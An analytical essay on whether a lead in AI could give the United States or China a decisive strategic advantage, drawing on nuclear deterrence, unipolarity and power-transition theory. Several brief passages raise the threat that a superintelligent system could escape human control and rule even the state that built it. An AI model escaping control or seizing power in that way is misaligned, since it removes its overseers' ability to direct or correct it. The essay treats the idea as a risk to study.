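# Can a technological lead in AI produce a decisive strategic advantage?

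## What would make an advantage decisive

A decisive strategic advantage is superiority great enough for one actor to impose its will on every rival, including nuclear powers, on matters vital to them, and to keep that position. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the phrase into the study of artificial intelligence (AI) in 2014 to describe what the first developer of a machine far cleverer than people might gain over everyone else. Some strategists and AI developers now claim that the first country to build far superior AI could dominate all the others. Sceptics expect that country to gain only a significant advantage, meaning superiority that improves its outcomes in war, bargaining or trade but leaves rivals able to refuse on matters vital to them. They think a nuclear-armed rival, for example, could still refuse any demand that threatened its survival.

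Whether a lead in AI would bring a decisive advantage or only a significant one matters for policy. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race for advanced AI. Katzke and Futerman (2024) observe in *The Manhattan Trap* that the case for such a race assumes the winner would gain a decisive military advantage, and that a rival who shares this assumption has grounds to attack before the race is over. If the winner would gain only a significant advantage, both the rush to win and the rival's alarm are harder to justify.

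### The competitors and the basic terms

The competition is mainly between the United States and China. In the United States, private companies rather than the government build the most capable systems. The best-known companies are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and their Chinese counterparts include Alibaba and DeepSeek. In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) noted a marked rise in efforts openly aimed at superintelligence, naming Meta, Alibaba and Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that plans no other product. States become involved because of the cost. Katzke and Futerman reasoned that only a rich state in control of laboratories, data centres and chip plants could host the first such project, which favoured the United States and its allies, with China as a possible competitor.

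Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. Superintelligence far exceeds humans in nearly all cognitive tasks. Many writers expect AI to advance from AGI to superintelligence through an intelligence explosion, which is rapid progress caused by AI systems improving AI systems. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, by the blogger pimpale, recounts how the statistician I. J. Good described the mechanism in 1965. A machine better than people at designing machines would design an even better one, and the cycle could continue until humans were far behind.

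Such a loop would change the value of a lead, which is the time a rival needs to reach the leader's current capability. While AI improves slowly, a rival six months behind has a slightly worse product. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that during an intelligence explosion, a rival months behind could have systems at about the human level while the leader's were well above it.

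Sceptics of these arguments point to nuclear weapons. A state has a second-strike capability if its nuclear forces can retaliate after absorbing an attack. States protect this capability by using silos, trucks and submarines to harden, move and hide their missiles, so that an attacker cannot count on destroying them all. Katzke and Futerman give the example of an all-out war with China that the United States might eventually win but would still not start, because it could lose a major city. The United States and the Soviet Union applied the same logic in a 1990 joint statement that gave priority to "highly survivable systems".

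In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, pimpale lists the conditions under which retaliation deters. Leaders must be able and willing to order it, and enough weapons must survive to carry it out. It must also hurt the attacker in a way that matters to them, which good shelters or missile defences might prevent. A disarming first strike destroys or disables so much of a rival's nuclear force that the rival cannot retaliate, or can do so only on a scale the attacker will tolerate. The paper treats the ability to do this to all other states at once as a decisive strategic advantage in itself. That would mean disarming both Russia, which has the world's largest arsenal, and China, which, according to the Atlantic Council's *Nuclear Priorities for the Trump Administration* (2026), is building towards parity with the United States.

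### Domination, victory and permanence

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes the holder of a decisive strategic advantage as having "technological and other advantages" sufficient for "complete world domination", as quoted by Mateusz, who wrote a critique of AI racing at the research group Convergence Analysis. The EA Forum's encyclopaedia entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that what counts as decisive depends on the circumstances. A technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and domination may require much more than the power to destroy.

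Bostrom's wording leaves open how long the domination must last. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), he described a singleton as a world order in which a single decision-making agency at the top can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy. An agency with a decisive technological lead could form one by stopping others from catching up. Once formed, it "might be perpetually stable", provided that surveillance and other security technologies suppressed internal challengers. Bostrom therefore treats permanence as something the leader might achieve by using the advantage.

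Aschenbrenner is concerned with military victory. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He says the resulting advantage would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents, because swarms of tiny drones could find and sabotage a rival's weapons and robot factories could produce thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile. The peace terms he proposes are more modest. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he would offer China a deal once it was clear that the United States would win. The United States would stay out of Chinese affairs, and in exchange China would accept a regime that stops the spread of superintelligence. This would leave the Chinese government in place, but China would have to concede on one of its most vital interests by giving up the one weapon that could restore its position.

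*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) explicitly distinguishes decisive superiority, a "strategic monopoly" whose holder could remake world affairs on its own terms, from a lesser "subnuclear dominance" that would not overturn nuclear deterrence. It also suggests that AI-driven surveillance might make a totalitarian regime unshakable, which is a stronger claim about permanence than Aschenbrenner makes for his democratic coalition.

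Later writers have defined the term both more broadly and more narrowly. The broadest definition is in *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which defines a decisive advantage as the ability to secure preferred outcomes across every lever of power and to sustain that position indefinitely. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) refers to military superiority sufficient "to effectively take over the world", but leaves open whether destroying rivals' nuclear and AI arsenals would be enough, and whether mass persuasion could be enough without force. The narrowest definition is pimpale's, under which an actor has a decisive advantage if it can halt everyone else's development of stronger technology while continuing its own, and if it plausibly has the political will to do so. Bostrom did not include willingness in the concept, but for pimpale, a weapon that its owner would never use, even in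 retaliation, can hardly count.

A state that could make Russia and China surrender their arsenals would have a decisive advantage even if it governed neither country, so world government does not seem necessary. But victory in battle alone does not seem to be enough, since governments have often been unable to keep what their armies won in war.

### Against whom, over what, at what cost, for how long

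Four tests distinguish the two kinds of advantage, and we can try them on the 1991 Gulf War, which Aschenbrenner uses to illustrate a decisive lead. An American-led coalition, with technology he estimates was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's, destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a ground war of 100 hours. Few victories in modern war look better when judged by the winner's losses. He counts 292 coalition dead against 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis, and 31 lost tanks against more than 3,000.

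Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the 1991 Gulf War does not show what the same military superiority would achieve against a state that has them. The coalition also did not make Iraq yield on everything. It drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait, but Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another twelve years. A state may give up a conquest, a market or a disputed border under pressure but fight to the end for its own survival or its regime. An advantage that wins only the lesser concessions is significant but not decisive, however lopsided the casualties.

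The harm that limits a leader's use of its advantage includes more than its own casualties. Mateusz asks whether a state could impose its values without doing unacceptable moral harm, and gives the example of North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose inhabitants have Stone Age tools and have responded violently to attempts at contact. The technological gap there is as wide as any on Earth, yet nobody imposes anything on the islanders. This is rather weak evidence, because no government stands to gain much by trying, as Mateusz partly concedes. But it does show that how much harm a leader will accept depends on what it wants. A bioweapon that killed 99 per cent of humanity might suit a terrorist group, pimpale notes, but would not be an option for a democracy.

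Decisive advantage differs from ordinary strategic advantage mainly in how long it lasts. *Strategic advantage in a competitive age* (Black, Dascalu and colleagues, 2023), which draws on twelve historical cases and was written for the British Ministry of Defence, defines a position of advantage as one in which an actor is more likely than others to reach its objectives in a given contest, crisis or conflict. It found that some advantages are fleeting because competitors counter them or shift the contest to ground where they are stronger, and a decisive advantage has to survive both responses.

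### The United States and North Korea

American relations with North Korea show that even an enormous advantage can fail to be decisive. The American economy is usually estimated to be several hundred times the size of North Korea's, perhaps a thousand times, and the United States is far stronger in both conventional and nuclear arms. Yet it has no usable option to invade North Korea or compel it to disarm. Compellence, the use of threats to make a rival change what it is doing, has failed against North Korea for decades. North Korea tested its first nuclear device in 2006 and in 2017 tested a missile that appeared able to reach the American mainland, despite being under sanctions for most of that time. Summits between Donald Trump and Kim Jong Un in Singapore in 2018 and Hanoi in 2019 did not bring disarmament.

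American superiority helps to deter an attack on South Korea and to shut the North out of most of world trade. But the United States cannot eliminate the North's arsenal or end its regime, both of which Pyongyang regards as vital. The obstacle is the harm the North could do in retaliation. Seoul is within range of its artillery, and Tokyo and possibly some American cities are within range of its missiles. The United States does well only on duration. Its superiority has lasted for generations, but that has not made up for the lack of an option to use it.

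North Korea's nuclear force is small, and nobody outside can be sure that it would survive a well-planned attack. It still deters the United States, because an American president would risk losing several cities if the attack failed. A disarming first strike must therefore be much more certain than "would probably succeed", and the standard is stricter still against Russia or China, which have far larger forces. The United States has a general superiority over North Korea in wealth and military forces, but nobody claims that it can find every launcher and stop every missile. Aschenbrenner predicts that AI will make this possible. The North Korean case therefore shows that overwhelming strength does not guarantee a decisive advantage, but it leaves open whether AI could supply the particular capabilities that the United States lacks today.

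### The argument in five premises

Amadori and colleagues give the name "dominance doctrine" to the view that the first state with sufficiently advanced AI will overpower the rest, and they set it out in three steps: automated research produces an insurmountable lead, the lead yields a decisive advantage, and the leader uses the advantage to neutralise its opponents. Each step runs together claims that could fail separately. Pulled apart, the argument has five premises:

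1. One state gains a large enough lead in AI.
2. The lead becomes fielded power.
3. That power defeats or bypasses nuclear retaliation.
4. Rivals neither copy the advance nor stop it in time.
5. The leader can use the advantage and hold the result.

How large a lead must be to be decisive depends on the speed of progress. Katzke and Futerman argue that a decisive advantage would require an extremely rapid or discontinuous leap in military capability, because under gradual improvement other states would run their own projects and stay roughly level. They add that a state might benefit from AGI by spreading it through its economy, even if it wasn't the first to develop it. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, took a similar view in the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), from an online reading group on Bostrom's book. He thought very fast changes in capability could be decisive,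 especially if they surprised most of the world, but otherwise saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

A state then has to turn its lead in the laboratory into practical capabilities. Critics summarised by pimpale doubt that this would be quick. New weapons require energy, materials and physical experiments as well as intelligence. Armed forces also have to integrate the weapons, which may malfunction in the field. A state that failed at this step would have the world's best AI but much the same military forces as before.

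A leading state with superior forces that cannot deal with nuclear retaliation would face Russia and China much as the United States faces North Korea today, but with more at risk. AI might help it prevent retaliation in several ways, including by disrupting the systems leaders use to issue launch orders. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that AI in an adversary's hands could pose new threats to nuclear command and control. It also observes that automated launch might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, and the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. A state that automated retaliation in this way would be harder to disarm by killing or isolating its leaders.

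Rivals will try to prevent a lead from becoming decisive. They may steal or reproduce the advance, or, as Hendrycks and colleagues expect, sabotage the leading project before it matures. Katzke and Futerman argue that the clearer it is in advance that a project will end in domination, the stronger the reason for rivals to interfere early, which is a problem for advocates of racing.

Finally, the leader must be willing to use its advantage. Human leaders are wary of risking everything they have for an even chance of doubling it. Dwight Eisenhower recoiled from preventive war on the Soviet Union because of the expected number of dead, even though American nuclear superiority was still great. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* reports Bostrom's view that many of the restraints on people would not apply to an artificial system. The leader must also hold on to what it wins. Mateusz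 cites Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq as wars in which a far stronger United States failed to install or keep the government it wanted. Mateusz's verdict of "abject failure" on all three is too sweeping for Iraq, where the invasion did remove Saddam Hussein, but the long insurgency that followed is a fair example of what can come after a quick victory. The leader also has to control the AI itself. According to Amadori and colleagues, the belief that it can do so separates the dominance doctrine from the expectation that superintelligence will escape human control altogether.

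A technological lead produces a decisive advantage only if every premise holds. If the lead is too small, others have the same technology at nearly the same time, and if the leader doesn't field the technology, it has nothing to use. Nuclear powers can refuse the leader's demands if they can still retaliate. If rivals catch up or break into the leader's systems, its superiority ends before it has decided the outcome. Other states keep their independence if the leader cannot use its superiority or hold what it wins.

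A significant advantage requires much less than a decisive one. A state with a real lead, and the forces and industry to use it, will do better in war against non-nuclear opponents, bargain from a stronger position and sell better products, even if every nuclear arsenal stays secure. Rivals that imitated the technology would shorten this advantage but would not undo what the leader had already gained. Rivals could prevent the advantage through sabotage, but only by stopping the state from gaining its lead or turning it into fielded power.

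The structure has a simple expression in probabilities. Write D for a decisive advantage reached by this route, S for a significant one, and P(2 | 1) for the probability of the second premise given the first. Then

P(D) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × P(4 | 1, 2, 3) × P(5 | 1, 2, 3, 4),

while P(S) is at least P(1) × P(2 | 1). If every factor were 0.8, a figure chosen only for illustration, the significant advantage would have a probability of at least 64 per cent and the decisive one about 33 per cent.

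The probabilities in the formula are conditional, which matters as much as the fact that they are multiplied. An intelligence explosion fast enough to produce a lead of several technological generations would also make the leader more likely to find hidden submarines and leave rivals less time to respond. A sceptic who estimates each premise as if it were independent of the others will therefore put the final figure too low. An enthusiast errs by assuming the explosion and concluding that all five premises follow from it. Faster research does not by itself make submarines detectable or a conquered country governable.

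## What a sole superpower can and cannot do

After the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, the United States had no rival of comparable strength for at least two decades. This is the closest modern case to the position that a leader in AI might hope to reach. Throughout that period, political scientists argued about what American superiority could achieve and how long it would last. Their arguments are most relevant to the claim that a leader can use its advantage and keep what it gains.

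### Unipolarity, hegemony and empire

Unipolarity is a distribution of power in which one state has no peer, though that state need not control the others. *Unrest Assured*, a 2011 paper by the political scientist Nuno Monteiro, uses control to distinguish unipolarity from hegemony. A sole superpower becomes a hegemon once it can control the external behaviour of all other states, for example by deciding what weapons they build and whom they fight. An empire goes further and denies its subjects the legal standing of independent states. Under unipolarity the other states keep their independence and live in anarchy, which in international relations means only that no authority stands above them. They can defy the superpower on issues that matter more to them than to it.

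Monteiro sorts these other states by their ability to resist. A major power cannot match the superpower's global reach but has a plausible chance of avoiding defeat in an all-out defensive war. A minor power has no such chance. His examples of major powers are the eight other nuclear-armed states, so North Korea is in the same class as China, while Japan, despite its wealth, is a minor power. A sole superpower in this sense has only a significant advantage, because the major powers can still refuse its demands. To gain a decisive advantage, and so become a hegemon, it would have to turn every major power into a minor one.

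Some early disputes about American power came from confusing these ideas. The columnist Charles Krauthammer announced the arrival of a single superpower in *The Unipolar Moment* (1990), after American forces rushed to Arabia to stop Iraq from advancing beyond Kuwait. Samuel Huntington objected in 1999 that the United States needed the cooperation of some other major countries on any issue, and he called the system "uni-multipolar". Krauthammer replied in *The Unipolar Moment Revisited* (2002) that expecting America to achieve all its goals everywhere by itself set a standard for "divinity". He was right that unipolarity does not require meeting that standard, but a decisive strategic advantage requires something close to it.

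### Wohlforth's threshold

Weaker states often respond to a dangerous one by balancing, or building arms or alliances to offset its strength. Many scholars in the early 1990s therefore expected new great powers to appear soon. William Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, argued that the new order was durable and peaceful. In his view, balancing works only up to a certain level of inequality, above which no single state can compete with the leader. A coalition would have to hold together while each member risked American hostility and hoped that the others would carry the burden. Any member that armed seriously would first alarm its own neighbours. Wohlforth concluded that other states then do better to side with the leader, or at least to avoid opposing it.

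Wohlforth argued that the end of the Cold War left the United States as the only pole, because only two states had qualified as poles in 1990 and the other, the Soviet Union, was gone. In the late 1990s the next-largest economy, Japan's, was about half the size of the American one at market exchange rates, and no other country's military budget was much more than a quarter of the American one. The United States also led in every element of power at once, which earlier leading states had not done. As Monteiro points out, Napoleonic France could not match the British navy, and the United States of the late 1940s faced stronger Soviet conventional forces on the Eurasian landmass. According to Monteiro, the United States around 2010 still had close to half of the world's military spending and a navy superior to all others combined. Its defence research budget alone equalled 80 per cent of China's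 total defence spending.

These numbers show how far ahead the country was, but not how large a lead makes a system unipolar. Wohlforth calls a system unipolar when a counterbalance is impossible, so the threshold is the point at which balancing stops making sense, and nobody can determine that point in advance from a table of shares. Anyone who applies his argument to a future lead in AI faces the same problem.

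In *World Out of Balance* (2008), Brooks and Wohlforth extended the claim from arms to other restraints. They found little evidence that trade, international institutions or the need to appear legitimate strongly held the United States back. A 2011 symposium on the book gives two reasons why other states had not balanced against the United States. They wanted to save money, and they did not want to provoke countermeasures before they were ready. A state that is waiting for the second reason will become a rival once it is ready, but one that is only saving money may never do so.

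China's growth led Brooks and Wohlforth to revise their terms. In a later article on China's rise, they called unipolarity "totally inadequate" for measuring how the American position had changed since 1991. They still expected the United States to remain the only state capable of being a superpower for a long time, and they placed China alone in the class below. *The Myth of Multipolarity* (Brooks and Wohlforth, 2023) maintains that the world is still unipolar, though with a less dominant leader. Military figures support this view more strongly than economic ones. In 2024 the United States accounted for about 37 per cent of world military spending and China for about 12 per cent. But China's economy was nearly two-thirds the size of America's at market exchange rates, a larger fraction than Japan's had been when Wohlforth first wrote.

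### Reasons to expect resistance

Kenneth Waltz, the leading theorist of the balance of power, argued in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000) that unipolarity is the least durable international arrangement, for two reasons. A dominant power with nobody to check it takes on too many tasks abroad and exhausts itself. Even if it behaves with restraint, weaker states worry about what it will do later. Waltz admitted that he could not predict from his theory how long a new balance would take to form, so his claim that unipolarity will not last is hard to refute.

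In 1993, Christopher Layne forecast that other great powers would emerge and end unipolarity by about 2010. In *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited* (2006), he accepted that none had yet emerged, but argued that believers in American primacy had mistaken the absence of a new distribution of power for an absence of balancing. States may try to offset the leader for years before their effort changes the distribution of power. Layne's argument is logically sound, but it also means that failed balancing looks much like the early stages of successful balancing.

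In a 2005 article, Robert Pape described "soft balancing", in which states use diplomacy, economic measures and international rules to delay or frustrate a superpower they dare not confront militarily. *Balancing in unipolarity* (2018) lists him among the writers who think the old balance-of-power theory no longer works as it did. His main example was resistance to the 2003 invasion of Iraq. France, Germany and Russia opposed the war at the United Nations, and Turkey's parliament refused to let American ground troops attack from its territory, but the invasion went ahead. Brooks and Wohlforth replied that ordinary policy disputes and domestic politics were enough to explain this conduct, without any wish to offset American power.

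Monteiro accepts much of Wohlforth's case, including that great powers cannot fight each other when there is only one, and that major powers will mostly accommodate it because their own weapons guarantee their survival. Minor powers have no such guarantee and, with the Soviet Union gone, no patron. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Iraqi foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, lamented that none of it would have happened if Iraq had still had Soviet backing. Some minor powers therefore try to arm themselves, ideally with nuclear weapons. The superpower wants to stop them because success would put them almost permanently beyond its reach. They have a reason to fight rather than concede, since they would probably lose what they wanted in a war but would certainly lose it by conceding. The superpower therefore becomes likely to launch a preventive attack, which is an attack made now to stop a state from becoming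 stronger later.

He supports this with a count of wars between states. The first two rows below come from his data, and the third is his number of wars divided by the number of calendar years.

| | Several great powers, 1816–1945 | Two, 1946–89 | One, 1990–2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of great-power years spent at war | 18% | 16% | 59% |
| Wars per great-power year | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| Wars involving a great power per calendar year | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.18 |

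On Monteiro's measures, unipolarity is by far the most warlike system. But those measures count each year once for every great power, so a period with seven great powers has a large denominator. Per calendar year, great powers went to war more often before 1945 than after 1990, and the earlier wars included both world wars. The unipolar figures also rest on one country and four wars, two of which became long occupations, and Monteiro calls the period too short for a test. The figures do refute the idea that a sole superpower can deter everyone, since the United States fought in 13 of its first 22 years without an equal.

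### The record since 1991

The United States beat opposing armies quickly. It drove Iraq from Kuwait in six weeks in 1991 and took Baghdad about three weeks after invading in 2003. The Taliban lost Kabul about five weeks after American bombing began in October 2001. No great power came to the defender's aid in any of these campaigns, which fits Wohlforth's account.

The attempts to remake the defeated countries went much worse. After twenty years of war, the Taliban took Kabul back in August 2021 as the last American forces were leaving. In Iraq the new political order survived, but the Islamic State captured Mosul in 2014, and American troops, who had left in 2011, returned to help retake it. Precision weapons and air power are very good at destroying an army in the open, but an occupier also needs to know which villagers belong to the insurgency, get people to obey a government it installed,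 and outlast opponents who live there and care more about the result.

Democratic politics limited the use of force even where the fighting was going well. During the 1999 war over Kosovo, President Clinton ruled out ground troops and kept aircraft above 15,000 feet to protect the crews. A month into the bombing no American had died, yet a resolution endorsing the campaign failed in the House of Representatives in a 213-213 tie. Serbia gave way after nine weeks, partly because Russia, which it had hoped would protect it, pressed it to accept. Wohlforth had identified an American failure to stay involved in the world as the main threat to the system, and votes like this one suggest that weak support at home could cause such a failure.

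The disarmament of Iraq between 1991 and 2003 is a less familiar case and perhaps a more useful one. The United States and its partners used inspectors, sanctions and air patrols to deny the country weapons of mass destruction, and they succeeded. American investigators concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological stockpiles and had not revived its nuclear programme. But the United States had not been sure of this, and it went to war in 2003 largely over weapons that no longer existed. An AI leader that wanted only to stop others from building superintelligence would also be imposing a prohibition, which is easier than imposing a new form of government. However, Iraq had no nuclear weapons to deter enforcement, and the leader would need to know whether its ban was working.

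Nuclear weapons have limited what the United States can do, much as Monteiro argued. He notes that some analysts thought it might be able to carry out a successful first strike even against Russia. Even if it could, this did not give it control over Russia, which invaded Georgia, a US partner, in 2008. The United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, after Iran had pursued the means to build a bomb for decades without testing one. It has not bombed the nuclear sites of North Korea, which has tested six nuclear weapons.

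China's economy grew from about 6 per cent of the size of America's in 1991 to its present size while the United States was at the height of its power. American governments did not use their superiority to prevent this. They traded with China and supported its entry into the World Trade Organization in 2001, because they expected to gain from its growth and hoped it would become friendlier. The United States arguably chose not to hold its position, rather than being unable to, but a serious effort to keep China poor would have been costly to American business and dangerous against a nuclear power. Layne's forecast came true late, and China did most of its balancing against the United States by getting richer.

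### Would an AI lead recreate the 1990s?

A lead in AI could put the United States back above Wohlforth's threshold if it spread widely enough through the economy and the armed forces. According to Adam Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* (2026), the United States had about 75 per cent of the total performance of the world's AI computing clusters in May 2025, and China had 15 per cent. That five-to-one lead is wider than the American lead over Russia in military spending in the late 1990s, but computing power is an input to one technology, whereas Wohlforth was measuring national strength as a whole. Segal still calls the AI world bipolar. Despite having far less computing power, China produced 15 notable AI models in 2024, compared with 40 from the United States and three from Europe.

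Segal thinks AI that rapidly improves itself could widen the gap so much that the middle powers never catch up. If China also fell permanently behind, and AI raised American output and arms production far above everyone else's, rivals might again decide that balancing was futile. The United States could then defeat minor powers quickly, keep many allies and set many of the terms of trade, as it could in 1999, but it still could not give orders to Russia or China. A lead past Wohlforth's threshold makes competing with the leader pointless, but it is decisive only if refusing the leader's demands is pointless too.

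Even the 1990s may be hard to repeat, because the United States reached its position when its rival collapsed, not by overtaking one that was still armed and watchful. *The Security Curve and International Politics* describes what a state can expect if it has to build up its power instead. At first, extra strength attracts allies and deters enemies. Further growth then frightens the allies and drives opponents to mobilise, and only a state that becomes strong enough to make resistance hopeless gets past this stage. An AI leader would have to pass through this dangerous stage while the states it was outpacing watched.

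Russia and China would also have less reason to stay calm than they had after 1991. Monteiro's theory, which best explains why major powers accepted the last sole superpower, holds that Russia and China can live with American superiority because it does not threaten their survival. If AI seemed likely to neutralise their nuclear forces, they would be in the position of Iraq or Iran, with no patron and no reliable means of defence. They would face the same temptation to arm or fight before it was too late, and would have far more to fight with than Iraq or Iran. The theory therefore gives grounds to expect that major powers would resist a sole superpower that was about to become a hegemon.

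How much other states could do depends on how much time they have. China took decades to close much of the economic gap, so Waltz's balance might come too late if an intelligence explosion took only months. Soft balancing could be quicker, and it might have more effect than it had in 2003, when Turkey's refusal closed one route into Iraq to the invaders. An AI leader needs chips, energy and sites for data centres, and a country that supplies one of them could withhold it. Segal lists all three as areas where middle powers hope to gain an advantage. Their leverage would shrink as the leader learned to make everything at home. The faster the explosion, the more likely Wohlforth is to be right rather than Waltz and Pape.

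### From anarchy to hierarchy

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, takes up the political scientist Maurizio Tinnirello's 2019 suggestion that AI could end international anarchy. On this view, a state that gained a decisive advantage through superintelligence could replace anarchy with a hierarchy in which other countries would be somewhat like provinces under a national government.

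This claim is hard to dispute as a matter of definition, since a state with a decisive advantage already sits at the top of a hierarchy. It describes what a decisive advantage would be but gives no independent reason to expect one. Rendall and his co-authors are themselves doubtful about achieving one. They call it potentially "a tall order" for the United States to reach superintelligence without a preventive war, and then either intimidate China into accepting its terms or disarm and overthrow the Chinese government with acceptable losses.

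They are more open about what superintelligence might do in principle. They quote Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh, who say it would have the powers people have traditionally ascribed to gods. They also compare humans speculating about whether it could defeat a nuclear deterrent to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, asks how anyone can usefully define something that by hypothesis nobody can yet conceive of. The three reply that a threat may be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. This is a fair answer to anyone who would dismiss the danger, but it does not help someone who wants to plan on winning, because being unable to imagine what superintelligence could do is no evidence that it could defeat a nuclear deterrent.

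A leader with such a system might avoid some of the causes of the failures in Kabul and Baghdad. Machines could patrol, so voters at home would see few casualties, and surveillance could pick out insurgents whom American soldiers could not identify. Inspections could become good enough for a government to verify that its prohibition was being obeyed, which nobody could do in Iraq. Rendall and his co-authors mention that AI might let countries make binding commitments, which would open new opportunities for coercive diplomacy. A leader that could bind itself to ask for nothing more would ease the fear of what a dominant power will want next, which is central to Waltz's argument. None of this would give an occupying power legitimacy, though a leader that relied on permanent surveillance and coercion might not need any.

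The record since 1991 therefore counts against the premise but does not refute it. It counts most heavily against plans to govern or transform other societies, and less against a narrow ban on rival AI projects, provided that the leader has first dealt with the nuclear forces of the states it means to bind. The leader would also need to keep control at home, which the United States did not have to worry about in the 1990s. Rendall and his co-authors warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator inside the country. Their greatest concern is that the system would escape control altogether and become the hierarch itself, ruling even the state that won the race.

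## What theories of rising and declining powers say about technology

Theorists of unipolarity started with a superpower already at the top. Older theories explain how a state gets there and what happens when another begins to overtake it. Their proponents agree that technology matters but disagree about why. Some think it matters because it raises a whole country's productivity, while others stress the temporary monopoly it gives the inventor or the way it changes what leaders expect. How much a country could gain by reaching advanced AI first depends on which of them is right.

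### Parity and dissatisfaction

The political scientist A. F. K. Organski set out power transition theory in *World Politics* (1958). A power transition occurs when a faster-growing challenger overtakes a dominant state. Organski thought growth inside countries shifted power more than changes in alliances did. Balance-of-power theorists had thought alliances mattered most, because they assumed a state could do little to increase its own strength quickly. Industrialisation had made Germany a danger to Britain, and Organski expected it to make China a great power.

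In *The War Ledger* (1980), Organski and Kugler traced national power to a country's size, its economic productivity and its government's ability to draw on people and resources for national purposes. Technology mainly affects productivity, but the government must also be able to use the results. For example, the United States has the most capable AI companies, but under this theory they add to national power only to the extent that the government can draw on them.

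Power transition theory describes the world as a pyramid. The dominant nation at the top has arranged the international order to suit itself and its friends. Some great powers reach full strength only after that order is set, and receive less from it than they think their power deserves. Such a state wants to change the rules, but while it is much weaker it would lose a war over them. The danger of war comes when it reaches parity with the dominant nation, because it then has both a reason to fight and a fair chance of winning. The older balance-of-power theory predicts the reverse, that rough equality keeps the peace and a state that pulls ahead attacks because it can.

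Organski and Kugler tested their theory by comparing the strongest states between 1860 and 1975 in pairs, over periods of about twenty years, using gross national product to measure power. For each pair, they recorded whether the two states were roughly equal, whether one was overtaking the other, and whether they fought a major war. They counted a war as major only if great powers fought on both sides and the losses were exceptionally heavy.

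| | Unequal | Equal, no overtaking | Equal, with overtaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| No major war | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Major war | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Five of the twenty pairs went to war, all of them among the ten in which one power overtook the other. The other five overtakings were peaceful. If the five pairs that fought had been chosen at random from the twenty, all five would have been overtakings less than 2 per cent of the time. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because some of the pairs fought in the same war and so are not independent.

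Power transition theorists use dissatisfaction with the international order to explain why some rising countries overtake the leading power peacefully and others do not. They say the United States passed Britain without a war because it was largely content with the order Britain had built. But researchers have not agreed on how to measure contentment. Jack Levy, a specialist on the causes of war, reviewed the research in *Roundtable XII-2* (DiCicco, Chong and colleagues, 2020), a discussion of a book by Steve Chan on Chinese-American rivalry. He wrote that tests of the theory rarely include dissatisfaction, and that every proposed measure, such as a country's choice of allies or its cost of borrowing, has met substantial objections. Without a measure that is independent of the outcome, a theorist can call any challenger satisfied once it has kept the peace.

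Scholars also disagree about when these wars begin. According to Levy, Organski thought the challenger would attack before it drew level with the dominant state, the 1980 study suggested it would attack afterwards, and research around 2000 moved back towards the earlier date. By convention, parity begins when the challenger has 80 per cent of the dominant state's power. China's economy is below that threshold at market exchange rates, but well above it after adjusting for lower Chinese prices. Levy also points out that a challenger still growing would do better to wait, so the state about to lose its lead has more reason to fight early.

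Organski and Kugler also found that the losers of major wars made up their losses in less than two decades, and that all the combatants ended up roughly where they would have been without the war. A leader that defeated its rival once would therefore face it again within a generation, unless it kept suppressing the rival's growth.

### Uneven growth, leading sectors and the fear of decline

Robert Gilpin's *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) explains why dominant states rarely stay ahead. In his account, a technological lead helps a state build an international order but does not last long enough to preserve it. States try to change the order when they expect to gain more than the change will cost them, and new technology alters the costs. Railways and steamships, for example, made distant territory cheaper to control. But the techniques spread, and rivals adopt them without having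 paid for the invention, while the dominant state spends more and more on defence and consumption. Eventually the strongest states are no longer the ones that benefit most from the rules, and Gilpin believed that great wars had usually resolved this mismatch.

George Modelski and William Thompson gave invention a larger role in *Leading Sectors and World Powers* (1996). They described waves of innovation, each lasting roughly half a century, in which a few new industries grow much faster than the rest of the economy. These leading sectors included cotton and iron in Britain, and later steel, cars and electronics in the United States. The country where such an industry begins has a temporary monopoly, and the profits help pay for a navy and a worldwide role. *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, published by the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, quotes the political scientist Daniel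 Drezner's summary that states become hegemons "through a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors".

This account is the most encouraging for a country that wants to build AI first, but the advantage it predicts is less than decisive. Imitators enter the new industry, profits fall, and the next wave may begin in another country. Modelski and Thompson's list of world leaders includes the Dutch Republic, which never had the power to dictate to France, and Portugal, whose crown passed to the king of Spain in 1580.

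Dale Copeland's *The Origins of Major War* (2000) argues that dominant military powers start major wars when they foresee a deep decline that they cannot otherwise prevent. One of his main examples is Germany in 1914. It had the strongest army in Europe, but its leaders saw Russia industrialising and expected Russian rearmament and railway building to be far advanced by 1917. In his account, they preferred to fight while they could still win, though historians dispute how deliberately Germany chose war. If Copeland is right, leaders' belief that a new technology will strengthen a rival can lead to war before the technology has that effect.

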